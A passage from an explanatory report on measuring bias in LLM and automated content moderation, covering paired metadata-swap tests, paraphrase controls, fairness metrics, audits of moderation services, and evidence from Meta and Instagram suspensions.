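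Opposite biases can cancel out and produce an even split. For example, a model might be harsher on location B in threat cases and harsher on location A in spam cases. The tester should therefore count verdict changes in each direction separately for each rule and language.

Small samples can hide real effects. With 200 posts and the same proportions, 8 posts would be removed only under B and 4 only under A. The statistic would be 1.3 and p about 0.25, which is not statistically significant. Running each of the 200 posts ten times is not equivalent to testing 2,000 posts, because the repeats measure the model's randomness on those posts and add no information about other posts.

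### Comparing the change with a harmless edit

Rerunning unchanged prompts is too weak a control, because rewording alone can change a model's answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9 percent of them. When they kept the gender the same and paraphrased one sentence, the answer changed in 14.1 percent, a statistically indistinguishable rate.

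Yang and colleagues then reanalysed an earlier study of 100 patient descriptions, which had reported that language models were sensitive to gender and writing style. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than repeated sampling alone would produce, but 12 of those 14 effects disappeared when they used a paraphrase as the comparison. Across all their measures, only 5 of 120 tests stayed significant, and none of the five involved gender.

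The paraphrase must change about as much text as the edit it is compared with. On one question, the flip rate rose from 6 to 14 percent as the share of altered text grew from 5 to 60 percent. A tester who compares a one-word change of city with a fully rewritten prompt will therefore miss real effects.

For a location test, harmless edits include swapping Leeds for Bradford or writing "Nigeria, Lagos" instead of "Lagos, Nigeria". If those edits push verdicts in one direction as strongly as swapping Leeds for Lagos does, the cause is probably the text of the field and not the place. Using ten cities per country also helps, because any single name brings its own associations. *CompAIssionate Other* (2026), a study of chatbot replies to people in distress, compares disclosures such as "I'm Muslim" or "I'm gay" with "I'm a student" and "I'm a teacher", which serve as controls for the effect of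 disclosing anything at all.

Yang and colleagues warn against treating a null result as proof of no effect, since their medical samples were small and a paraphrase can slightly alter meaning. Their method did detect bias in a larger test, which asked Qwen3-32B to identify each person's profession from 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, but changing a man to a woman consistently moved the model's scores away from "professor". Most of these shifts were too small to change the answer. In moderation, such shifts would matter wherever a platform uses the score itself, for example to decide how far to demote a post. Testers should record scores as well as verdicts where they can, though many commercial models do not provide scores.

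### Where paired tests go wrong

Some test pairs describe users who are very unlikely to exist. A record with a Lagos location, a profile in Finnish and a government badge may produce an odd verdict because that combination is so unusual. It is safer to draw the replacement values from real accounts and reject combinations that never occur.

Edits can also change more than the tester intended. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) used a language model to rewrite sentences in different dialects, checked a sample, and judged that the rewrites kept the meaning. But in one of their examples, a sentence about wanting to shoot children became a "British" version that recommends a "good ol' fashioned British bashing". The verdict changed from hateful to not hateful, but the proposed act had changed as well as the dialect.

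A test that changes one field at a time would miss interactions between fields. For example, a location might have no effect on its own but a large effect when the profile also mentions a religion. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), another chatbot study, combines two ages, two genders and two nationality descriptions to give eight versions of every prompt. The number of versions doubles with each added two-value field, so a platform will usually have to choose the combinations that matter most.

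Testing many fields produces false alarms. If a platform tests 20 fields that don't affect the verdict and accepts any result with p below 0.05, it has about a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0025 here. The location effect in the worked example would still be significant at that threshold.

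Context sometimes ought to change the verdict, which is the hardest problem for these tests. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) asked six transgender and non-binary annotators to judge posts containing slurs against LGBTQ people. The annotators labelled 15.5 percent of cases harmful when they assumed the author belonged to the group the slur names, and 82.4 percent when they assumed an outsider had written the same kinds of post. A test that counted every changed verdict as bias would wrongly classify a model as biased for agreeing with these annotators.

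For such posts, the tester needs a correct answer for each version, preferably from people in the affected community, and should count a changed verdict as an error only when it departs from those answers. No single rule will produce them all. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which covers three slurs, modeled whether annotators would report a post. The poster's group membership was the feature the model used most often, but its weight differed from slur to slur.

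Law can also make location relevant. Yadav, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing*, studied tweets that Twitter had withheld in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia while leaving them visible elsewhere. Those cases depend on the country where people read the post, so a platform should record that country separately from the author's location. It should also give the model the legal rule rather than assume the model knows it. Without training on past cases, GPT-4o identified withheld posts with only 53 percent accuracy.

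### What experiments have found

No published experiment appears to have changed an account's follower count or location inside a platform's working enforcement system and compared the verdicts. This is probably because only the platform, or an auditor it admits, can edit one field in a stored case and run it again. The closest evidence comes from laboratory prompts and related tasks.

The earliest research on this question examined dialect. According to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the cause was the labels in the training data. Human annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect. The problem persists in older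 software still in use. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that the classifier toxic-bert scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic, on average, than standard American English.

Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of whether a user's location changes the verdict, in *Hate Personified*. They put "The following statement was made in" and a country name before each post, then asked whether the post was hateful. They ran 1,580 English posts through FlanT5-XXL and 500 through GPT-3.5, and compared the verdicts with those of annotators in the United States, Australia, the United Kingdom, South Africa and Singapore. With FlanT5-XXL, naming the country improved agreement with the annotators of all five countries. With GPT-3.5, agreement was higher for the three Western countries than for South Africa and Singapore.

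The findings of Masud and colleagues support giving the model a country when the meaning of a post depends on it, but only weakly support doing so as a general policy. Both models are old, and the study measured agreement with local opinion, not whether users in one country lost more posts. More worryingly, when the researchers told the models what percentage of people had called a post hateful, the number influenced the label. A platform that shows its model a count of user reports may therefore let an organised group get a post removed by reporting it many times.

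Malik and colleagues tested ethnicity more directly, on 3,000 sentences and four models. They signalled the speaker's ethnicity either explicitly, with a phrase such as "The Indian person said", or implicitly, by rewriting the sentence in a dialect. The table gives the lowest and highest shares of changed verdicts among five groups: African American, British, Indian, Jamaican and Singaporean.

| Model | Ethnicity stated | Sentence rewritten in dialect |
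|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12–24% | 12–15% |
| Llama-3-70B | 3–4% | 9–13% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10–13% | 20–23% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2% | 8–11% |

For three of the four models, dialect changed more verdicts than a stated ethnicity did, and the larger models' verdicts changed less often. However, these are flip rates, and Malik and colleagues had no paraphrase control. Rewriting a whole sentence in dialect alters far more text than adding a short phrase about ethnicity, so some of the difference between the columns is probably ordinary sensitivity to wording.

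The direction of the changes is also unclear. According to the introduction, more flips occurred among sentences first judged not hateful, but in the results, the two larger models mostly kept that verdict and most models changed "hateful" to "not hateful". The explicit phrase also turns each post into a quotation, which may make it seem less hateful. The finding most relevant to wrongful penalties is that verdicts on harmless sentences were more likely to change to "hateful" when the sentences were rewritten in African American or Jamaican dialect than in the other dialects.

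Dorn and colleagues tested whether models could correctly use information about a post's author. They gave three language models posts containing reclaimed slurs and, in one condition, stated that a member of the relevant group had written the post. The statement made little difference to LLaMA 2. Without it, 19 percent of the in-group posts the model flagged were harmful by the annotators' standard, and with it 18 percent. Adding four worked examples with explanations raised the figure to 40 percent, but the share of harmful posts the model caught fell from 92 to 78 percent. All the models did even worse on posts whose own wording made the author's membership clear ("some of us"). The models are old, and the collection consists of 109 templates filled with different slurs, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that a model may receive the right context and still fail to use it.

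A more recent experiment, on a different task, found that nationality had an effect in a clear direction. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models how much they agreed with 4,800 statements and varied the supposed author, collecting 192,000 ratings. All four agreed less when told that the author was "a person from China". The Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner had the largest overall drop, about 6 percent, and its agreement on international politics fell by about 24 percent.

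In one case, DeepSeek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwanese independence fell from 85 percent when the statement was attributed to "a person" to zero when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation was that somebody from China should hold the opposite view. If that happened in moderation, a Chinese dissident could receive a harsher verdict than a foreigner for the same words.

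The closest thing to a controlled test of follower count comes from research on ranking. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) had Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o Mini repeatedly choose 10 posts from pools of 100. They used 10,000 posts by 1,000 people whose demographics they knew from a survey. The models' choices were only slightly more related to follower count when the prompt included account data than when it contained the text alone. Likes had a much stronger influence, and because popular accounts collect more likes, showing likes also favoured accounts with large followings. Adding the posters' demographics to the platform data changed little. Recommending a post is a different decision from penalising one, so these results don't show that follower count is harmless in enforcement.

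Observational data cannot show whether user details change the verdict. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) includes follower count and verified status in its statistical models of tweet removal. But popular users write different posts and are reported more often, and an outsider often cannot tell whether the platform or the author deleted a particular tweet.

In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues sent 1,118 sensitive queries to 15 language models from 12 locations and collected over 700,000 replies. The models gave evasive or partial answers to 14.3 percent of queries in the German setting and 24.9 percent in the Zulu one. This is unequal access to information, but work like this measures how often chatbots avoid answering their own users, although people sometimes cite it as evidence of location bias in moderation. A model that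 avoids a question in Zulu might be lenient, harsh or neutral when it judges somebody else's post in Zulu.

### Rule wording and model choice can matter more

A verdict can also depend on choices unrelated to the user. In their Spotify experiment, Palla and colleagues found that changing only a rule's punctuation could change verdicts. Other researchers have found the opposite failure, in which the rule changes substantially but the verdict stays the same.

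Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, gave models 2,000 texts to judge under four sets of rules. Their invented shopping site, for example, forbids all insults in reviews, while their esports chat forbids insults about gender but permits most others. They tested over 20 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that the models often failed to change their verdicts when the rules changed, especially when a rule permitted something that safety training discourages.

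*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) distinguishes three things a rule might prohibit: offensive wording, harmful intent and usable instructions for causing harm. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models often gave the same verdict regardless of which one the prompt specified. Under the wording rule, they tended to flag jokes and quotations that the rule expressly exempted. Under the intent rule, Gemini found only a quarter of the violations in one set of online comments. These figures are approximate because the correct answers were based on another model's scores, which agreed only partly with existing human labels. The pattern still suggests that a model could misjudge the Lagos student's post, which contains the words of a threat without the intent.

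Longer definitions may not help models distinguish reclaimed slurs from derogatory ones. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight moderation systems and general-purpose models on 300 posts containing both kinds of use. Adding explicit definitions of the two uses changed the models' justifications more than their verdicts. No system reliably agreed with community annotators, and all did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. Systems with a policy built in during training did not respond to new definitions at all.

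Changing the model can have a large effect even when the prompt stays the same. Muminovic (2025), in *Moderating Harm*, gave three models the same short instruction and 5,080 YouTube comments, of which 3,746 were harmless. Claude 3 Opus wrongly flagged 83 of the harmless comments (2.2 percent), GPT-4.1 flagged 143 (3.8 percent) and Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged 354 (9.5 percent). Switching from the most lenient model to the strictest would have penalised another 7 in every 100 harmless comments, compared with the 2-point change in the location example. Part of that gap is a trade-off, because Gemini also caught 87.5 percent of the harmful comments, while Claude caught only 72 percent. The prompt also contained no detailed policy, so each model applied its own standard of harm.

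A 2-point location effect can matter even if a strict model has a larger effect, because it falls on the same people every time they post and can disappear in the average. A strict model burdens everyone who uses the platform, and the company can see the total. A platform should measure both effects by testing every combination of two locations, several wordings of the rule and several models, ideally on the same posts. If location B does worse under every wording and model, the bias is robust. If it does worse under only one wording, rewriting the rule may remove the bias.

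Passing a test also doesn't show that a later version of the system would pass. Meta's reported move from Gemini to Muse Spark would have made any earlier paired tests out of date, even if the rules stayed the same. Neumann and colleagues recommend checking a prompt's effects across the whole prompt stack. In practice, that means rerunning a fixed set of pairs before each new model, prompt or rule goes live.

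### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to leave the field out of the prompt. A model can't respond to a location it never receives, so this removes the field's direct effect on the verdict without further evidence, provided the surrounding code doesn't use the field either. The drawback is that the model loses context that would sometimes have helped, such as when a post uses regional slang.

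For spam and fake accounts, the accuracy lost by hiding a field depends on how informative that field still is. In *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026), verified status strongly separated people from bots, but the data predate X's sale of verification in late 2022. The signal is weaker now, according to the study, so hiding a paid badge probably reduces accuracy less than older results suggest. Account age is also less reliable because people can buy old accounts with a believable history.

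A post can reveal its author's identity even when the identity fields are hidden. When Pagan and colleagues gave three models only the text of posts, all three still under-selected posts by Black authors, by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points. After the researchers accounted for topic, length, tone and similar features, the difference remained significant for only one model. Much of the gap therefore came from the models' preferences for content features that differ between groups, and removing a race or location field would not change those preferences. The recommended posts came from accounts with about 57,000 followers on average, compared with 6,300 for the posts passed over, although the models had not seen follower counts.

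A platform can instead keep a field and restrict its use. The easiest way is to add an instruction such as "Ignore the user's location when judging threats". None of the experiments described here tested such an instruction in moderation, and the findings of Dong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues give little reason to rely on one.

A restriction in code is stronger. The software could send the model the post and the conversation first, and add the country only when the model identifies a word whose meaning varies by region. The Lagos joke would not reach the second step. This requires a second model call in some cases, and the platform has to check that the model recognises regional words. Worked examples could make the second step more accurate, but Dorn and colleagues' results suggest that the platform should watch for an increase in missed violations.

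Averaging over swapped values works differently. The platform runs each post under a fixed list of locations, say ten, and averages the model's scores:

final score = (score under location 1 + … + score under location 10) / 10

The model judges every post once with each of the same ten locations, so the user's real location cannot affect the result. But the model also loses any useful context from the real location, and the platform pays for ten calls instead of one. Unlike deleting the location field, this method spares the model from having to make its own assumption, which may be that the speaker is American. The choice of locations still matters, because a list of ten Western cities would build in the same assumption. None of these studies measured how well averaging works for enforcement decisions.

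The swapped runs may be more useful for flagging cases for human review. If a verdict changes with the location, the case probably depends on something a person should look at. In the worked example, sending every such case to a reviewer would mean 120 reviews per 2,000 posts. At a million similar posts a day, that would be 60,000 daily reviews, many of them caused by ordinary randomness. A large platform might therefore limit this check to removals and suspensions.

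Changing the model could address bias that comes from the text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that all six open models it tested favoured standard American English, even when the user was writing in African American English. Activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs, reduced this preference more than prompting or additional training. Steering requires access to the model's internals, which a platform renting a closed model does not have. The study also measured which dialect the models preferred, not their moderation verdicts.

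For most rules about what a post says, the evidence favours leaving user metadata out of the first judgment and adding a field only where a paired test shows that it corrects more verdicts than it makes wrong. After a field is removed, a paired test that swaps its values will show no effect, because the prompt stays the same, even if the model misreads every post in Nigerian English. To detect such misreadings, the platform has to compare the model's mistakes on real posts from different groups.

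## Measuring unequal errors across groups

To compare a model's mistakes between groups, a platform needs a sample of real posts and a trustworthy answer for each one. It can then sort each group's posts by whether they broke a rule and whether the model removed them, and calculate four measures:

- The removal rate is the share of all posts that the model removes.
- The false positive rate is the share of rule-abiding posts that it wrongly removes.
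- The false negative rate is the share of rule-breaking posts that it misses.
- Precision is the share of removals that are correct.

Measures of unequal error divide by different totals, so one can show a group faring worse than another while a second shows it faring better. A gap in any of them may be a sign of disparate impact, which is a worse outcome for one group under a system that does not name the group.

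### A worked example

Suppose groups A and B each publish 10,000 posts. Five percent of A's posts and 1 percent of B's break a rule. In both groups, the model catches 90 percent of the violations and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other posts.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts | 500 | 100 |
| Rule-abiding posts | 9,500 | 9,900 |
| Correct removals | 450 | 90 |
| Wrong removals | 190 | 198 |
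| All removals | 640 | 288 |
| Removal rate | 6.4% | 2.9% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 2% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 70% | 31% |

Both groups and the platform can cite accurate figures about the model. Members of A can complain that it removes their posts more than twice as often as B's. The platform can answer that a rule-abiding post has a 2 percent chance of removal in either group. Members of B can object that 69 percent of their removals are wrong, compared with 30 percent of A's.

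B's removals are less reliable because B's members break the rule less often. The model has only 100 violations to find among their posts and 9,900 harmless posts to make mistakes on. If p is the base rate, the share of a group's posts that break the rule, then:

precision = p × (1 − false negative rate) / [p × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − p) × false positive rate]

For group B, precision is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0198), or 31 percent. Two groups with the same error rates but different base rates must have different precision, unless the model never flags a harmless post or never catches a violation.

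Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in 2017, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result for risk scores in 2016. Both papers responded to a dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both statements could be true because the groups' recorded reoffending rates differed.

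If a platform equalizes one measure across groups, another becomes unequal. To raise B's precision to A's 70 percent while still catching 90 violations, the platform would have to cut B's wrong removals from 198 to 38. B's false positive rate would then be about 0.4 percent, and a rule-abiding member of A would be five times as likely as a rule-abiding member of B to have a post removed. Equalizing removal rates would be even worse, because B has only 100 violations and removing 640 of its posts would mean at least 540 wrong removals.

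A more accurate model reduces the conflict. If the false positive rate fell to 0.1 percent in both groups, about 2 percent of A's removals and 10 percent of B's would be wrong. The gap would remain, but it would affect far fewer people.

### Which measure suits which penalty

For removal decisions, the false positive rate is the best starting point. People who have followed the rules can reasonably expect that their chance of losing a post will not depend on their group. The false negative rate also matters, but mostly to the people posts target, who are harmed when a model misses a threat. A platform should therefore compare false positive rates across authors' groups and false negative rates across targets' groups.

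A platform can calculate the removal rate without knowing which removals were correct, which makes the rate useful for flagging possible problems. In the example, it would flag group A, even though its members face the same error rates as everyone else. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate, but it can't establish that anything is wrong.

Suspension calls for high precision because the penalty is severe. Setting a minimum precision for every group is more practical than requiring equal precision across groups. For example, a platform could require that at least 95 percent of suspensions be correct in each group it can measure. The impossibility result does not rule out such a minimum, but the platform may have to miss more violations to meet it.

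Small gaps in error rates between groups also grow when suspension depends on repeated violations. Suppose a platform suspends accounts after three strikes, and a user publishes 100 harmless posts. If the model wrongly flags 1 percent of such posts, and each mistake is independent, the user has about an 8 percent chance of suspension. If the error rate doubles to 2 percent, the chance quadruples to about 32 percent. Real mistakes are not independent. A model that misreads someone's dialect once will probably do so again, so the harm will fall even more heavily on particular people. A platform therefore has to measure wrongful suspensions per account as well as wrongful removals per post.

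Demotion is usually a matter of degree, so counting right and wrong verdicts misses much of its effect. If the platform reduces a post's reach in proportion to the model's score, two groups could have identical removal rates while rule-abiding posts by one of them lose twice as many views. The platform should compare the average reach that rule-abiding posts lose in each group. It should also check whether the scores are calibrated, meaning that posts with the same score break the rule equally often in every group. Users rarely complain about demotions they don't know about, so the platform has to look for these errors itself.

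### Audits of automated filters

Published audits cover detection tools more thoroughly than enforcement by LLMs. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, which streamers on the video platform Twitch use to filter live chat. They set up private streams, had bots post more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets, and recorded which ones AutoMod blocked.

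With every discrimination filter at its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22 percent of the hateful comments and blocked about 16 percent of the harmless ones. It did worst on implicit hate, which insults a group without using slurs, and caught only 6 to 7 percent of it in two datasets. When the researchers replaced the ordinary name of each group with a slur in 110 hateful comments that AutoMod had missed, it blocked all of them.

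AutoMod's reliance on particular words also produced false positives. Twitch's guidelines permit sensitive terms in educational or empowering uses, so Shukla and colleagues had GPT-4o write statements of that kind using 20 sensitive phrases. AutoMod blocked 89.5 percent of the statements at a middle setting and 98.5 percent at the strictest. The examples were deliberately difficult, so these figures don't estimate how often AutoMod blocks ordinary harmless chat.

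AutoMod was also better at blocking hate against Black people, men and people with mental disabilities than hate against the other groups. A separate word filter that acts before AutoMod explains part of the difference. With the race and religion filter off, the word filter accounted for 37.4 percent of the anti-Black hate that Twitch caught, but only 6.1 percent of the anti-Jewish hate and 8.6 percent of the anti-Muslim hate.

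AutoMod uses machine-learning filters with fixed categories, so these results do not describe an LLM adjudicator. They are good evidence that Twitch protected some groups less well than others, at least on these datasets. They do not show that AutoMod treated authors from different groups unequally, because the datasets identify whom a comment is about, not who wrote it. A filter that reacts to "queer" will probably block more harmless messages from queer users, but the researchers did not measure this.

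In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) studied five commercial content moderation services that smaller platforms can rent. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each provide one, and the fifth is Perspective, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. The researchers sent more than five million queries in 2024, using four datasets with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. Each service scores text in fixed categories, and the customer decides what score is high enough to act on.

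The table gives the overall error rates on HateXplain, a collection of short posts with mostly explicit hate, and ToxiGen, a largely machine-written collection of implicit hate.

| Service | Harmless posts flagged, HateXplain | Hateful posts missed, HateXplain | Harmless posts flagged, ToxiGen | Hateful posts missed, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44% | 20% | 7% | 52% |
| Google | 77% | 4% | 39% | 36% |
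| Microsoft | 61% | 10% | 16% | 64% |
| OpenAI | 41% | 9% | 6% | 33% |
| Perspective | 42% | 21% | 1% | 75% |

Error rates for some groups are much higher than the averages. In one set of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them hateful, Google's service flagged 385, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Hartmann and colleagues found that, across the services, harmless texts about Black, LGBTQ, Jewish and Muslim people were flagged too often, including replies that argued against hate speech. The services also often missed hate against disabled people.

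Precision falls when hateful texts are rarer, so a customer can't expect the precision measured in a test where half the texts are hateful to hold in normal use. On Civil Comments, a dataset of longer texts, Amazon's service wrongly flagged 7.5 percent of harmless comments and missed 8.1 percent of hateful ones, for a precision of about 92 percent. If only 1 percent of a platform's comments were hateful, the same error rates would give a precision of 11 percent, meaning about eight of every nine flags would be wrong.

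The researchers also swapped group names in otherwise identical sentences, a method similar to the single-field tests of user data. Terms for LGBTQ people raised the hate scores of harmless sentences in every service, and "gay" had an especially large effect. Terms for Latino people often lowered the scores compared with "white". Because only the group name changed, this is evidence of bias and not merely of different outcomes. However, the bias depends on which group a text mentions, so it affects anyone who writes about these groups.

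None of the five services judged posts against a platform's own written rule. Most of the companies do not disclose what type of model they use, and the services may have changed since 2024. The results are most relevant to platforms that screen posts with such a service before an LLM reviews them, since the LLM can't restore a harmless post that the service has already removed.

### Surveys of users who lost posts or accounts

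Surveys can reach people who post directly and record who they are. In a 2021 study, *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues asked 909 people in the United States whether a platform had removed their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. The researchers oversampled transgender people, racial minorities and conservatives.

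| Group | Lost content | Lost an account |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender | 26% | 10% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Politically moderate | 25% | 10% |
| Black | No significant difference | 16% |
| White | No significant difference | 10% |

After the researchers accounted for age, income, education and other traits, transgender participants had about three times the odds of losing content and four times the odds of losing an account. Compared with moderates, conservatives had 1.8 times the odds of losing content and 2.9 times the odds of losing an account. Compared with white participants, Black participants had 2.5 times the odds of losing an account.

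The three groups had different kinds of content removed, which those numbers don't show. In a second survey, Haimson and colleagues asked about specific removals and analysed the answers of 207 people from the three groups. Conservatives more often described posts that probably broke the rules. Of 70 conservatives, 14 had lost content that the researchers judged to be clearly false, often about Covid-19, and 10 had lost sexual content that the platform banned.

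Fourteen of the 66 transgender participants described content that a platform removed as "adult" even though it appeared to follow the guidelines, such as educational links about gender-affirming surgery. Eleven of the 100 Black participants had posts about racism or racial justice removed, compared with one of the 70 conservatives. The evidence of false positives is therefore stronger for transgender participants than for conservatives, although both groups reported high rates of removal.

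This is still weaker evidence than an audit of the posts. The researchers saw only what participants chose to write about the removals, and had to judge from those descriptions whether a post had broken a rule. They disclosed that they were all politically liberal, which matters because they had to decide what counted as misinformation or hate speech. The survey also counted people rather than posts, and people who post more often have more chances to have something removed. Participants attributed about 23 percent of the content removals to volunteer moderators or other users. The surveys predate LLM adjudicators and cover many platforms, so they show unequal experiences of moderation in general, with some signs of bias in the second survey.

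### Arabic, Hebrew and languages with little data

Language is easier to study than ethnicity because platforms already record it. The best-known comparison covers Facebook and Instagram during the violence in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. BSR, a consultancy Meta commissioned to investigate, reported in 2022 that Meta had wrongly removed too much Arabic content relative to the number of users and left up too much violating Hebrew content.

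One cause was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so its software searched Arabic posts for violations much more actively. BSR also thought that the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate on the Palestinian dialect, partly because they had learned from reviewers who did not understand it well. BSR found no sign of intentional bias, but concluded that Meta's choices had an unintentionally biased effect.

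LLMs did not make these decisions. BSR had access to internal data, which makes its conclusion more credible than a count of complaints, but it published no error rates that outsiders could check. Meta's rules against praising banned organisations, which include Hamas, apply far more often to Palestinian speech, so some of the difference in removals would have existed even with perfect classifiers.

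Internal Facebook documents leaked in 2021 show why the choice of measure matters. According to press reports, the company's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". This almost certainly meant that 77 percent of the software's deletions were wrong, a precision of 23 percent. If the software had deleted 77 percent of all non-violent Arabic posts, Facebook would have lost most of its Arabic content. A precision of 23 percent is a serious failure, but the false positive rate could still have been low.

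BSR described Meta's enforcement as too strict in one language and too lax in the other. A platform can partly correct this by building the missing classifier and adjusting its thresholds. A different problem arises when a model reads a language badly, because it then wrongly flags more permitted posts and also misses more violations. Adjusting thresholds won't fix that, so the platform needs a better model for that language or reviewers who speak it.

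LLMs may help with the second problem, since they can apply what they learned in one language to another. But they are trained mostly on English, and low-resource languages, which have little written material online, have the least training data and are tested the least. Hartmann and colleagues note that studies of moderation software in languages such as Hindi and Arabic often find worse performance than in English, but their own audit and the Twitch audit used only English. Meta's 98 percent figure for language coverage measures availability, not accuracy.

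### Queer and progressive accounts on Instagram in 2026

During 2026, many LGBTQ businesses and organisations reported that Meta had suspended their Instagram accounts without explanation. Several Berlin clubs lost their accounts in the spring, according to *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). In July, DNA's *Your Favourite Gay Bar Is Vanishing On Instagram* (2026) counted at least five affected gay and queer venues in Sydney and Melbourne. *Meta restores LGBTQ+ Instagram accounts after unexplained suspensions* (Wells, 2026) reported that Meta restored accounts belonging to a number of venues, publications and community figures in September. According to Out's *Meta had to be shamed into restoring queer club pages* (2026), the company relented only after politicians and the media became involved.

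The suspensions continued on 20 October, when Meta suspended the Orlando nightclub Anthem two days after the city's Pride weekend. The Advocate's *Why does Meta keep suspending the Instagram accounts of gay bars?* (2026) reports that the owner told followers the notice cited the Community Standards but identified no post or policy. In late November, Assigned Media's *Meta has a Censorship Problem* cited a count by the advocacy group Repro Uncensored of more than fifty LGBTQ accounts suspended in one week. All Out's *Hey Meta* puts the worldwide total in the hundreds.

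These reports are convincing evidence that Meta made mistakes, since it reversed some of the suspensions, but they don't establish whether it made more mistakes about queer accounts than about others. Repro Uncensored looks for LGBTQ cases, so its list would be long even if Meta wrongly suspended every kind of account at the same rate. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, described mistaken deletions on Facebook and Instagram as a general problem. To show bias, an investigator would need to compare the rate of wrongful suspension among queer venues with the rate among similar venues, such as other nightclubs of the same size in the same cities with equally revealing photographs.

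The role of LLMs is also unknown. Ströbele Romero considers Meta's move to AI enforcement a contributing cause, which is plausible given the timing, but Meta has not disclosed which system suspended these accounts. The suspensions could have come from an LLM, an older classifier, a security check or a response to mass reports from hostile users.

A suspension that looks politically biased can have another cause. In October, Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, a coalition protesting against President Trump, during nationwide demonstrations. Meta apologised for what it called an automated mistake by its security system, according to Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026). Meta's engineers said an AI tool had triggered the system through "reading" activity on the accounts, Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered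 No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026) reported. If that is right, the suspension had nothing to do with the coalition's opinions, and no language model had judged its posts. But only Meta can check the explanation, and losing an account during a protest does an organisation the same harm whatever the cause.

### When groups break rules at different rates

The most common objection to evidence of disparate impact is that some groups break the rules more often. This objection is sound when the evidence is removal rates. Tech Policy Press' research review *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform Censorship* found little evidence that platforms disproportionately moderate conservatives because of their views. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Mosleh and colleagues found that Twitter had suspended Trump supporters more often than Biden supporters after the 2020 election. The Trump supporters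 had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when groups of only Republicans rated the sites, so a politically neutral rule against misinformation would have produced unequal suspensions.

Comparing error rates accounts for how many of each group's posts broke the rule, but it can still mislead. Hartmann and colleagues point out that it assumes the groups' posts are equally difficult to judge. If one group's harmless posts include more jokes that look like threats, a model will wrongly flag more of them even if it is not biased against the group. A platform can check this by comparing posts of the same type, such as jokes with jokes. If the gap disappears, the model's weakness with jokes is the cause. The group's harmless posts are still wrongly flagged more often, so the platform still has a reason to improve how the model judges jokes.

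A base rate also depends on the rule. If a platform bans a word that a community uses affectionately, members of that community will break the rule more often. A model could enforce the ban with perfect accuracy, and so have equal error rates in every group. The unfairness would be in the rule, and no measure of enforcement accuracy would detect it. Removal rates are useful here because a difference between groups can prompt the platform to reconsider the ban.

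### When the labels are biased

Error rates are only as accurate as the labels used to calculate them. Suppose annotators unfamiliar with Nigerian English read 1,000 harmless posts and wrongly label 100 as threats. A model that flags exactly those 100 has a measured false positive rate of zero, although the true rate is 10 percent. An audit using these labels would miss the bias. This is a real risk when companies train models on past moderation decisions and then test them on other past decisions.

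Hartmann and colleagues found direct evidence of doubtful labels. Two of them reread 928 supposed false positives and 1,086 supposed false negatives. They judged about 10 percent of OpenAI's false positives and 13 percent of Perspective's to be hateful after all. They considered 7 to 12 percent of the false negatives harmless, depending on the service, and were unsure about many others. Even after discussing their criteria, the two coders agreed only moderately.

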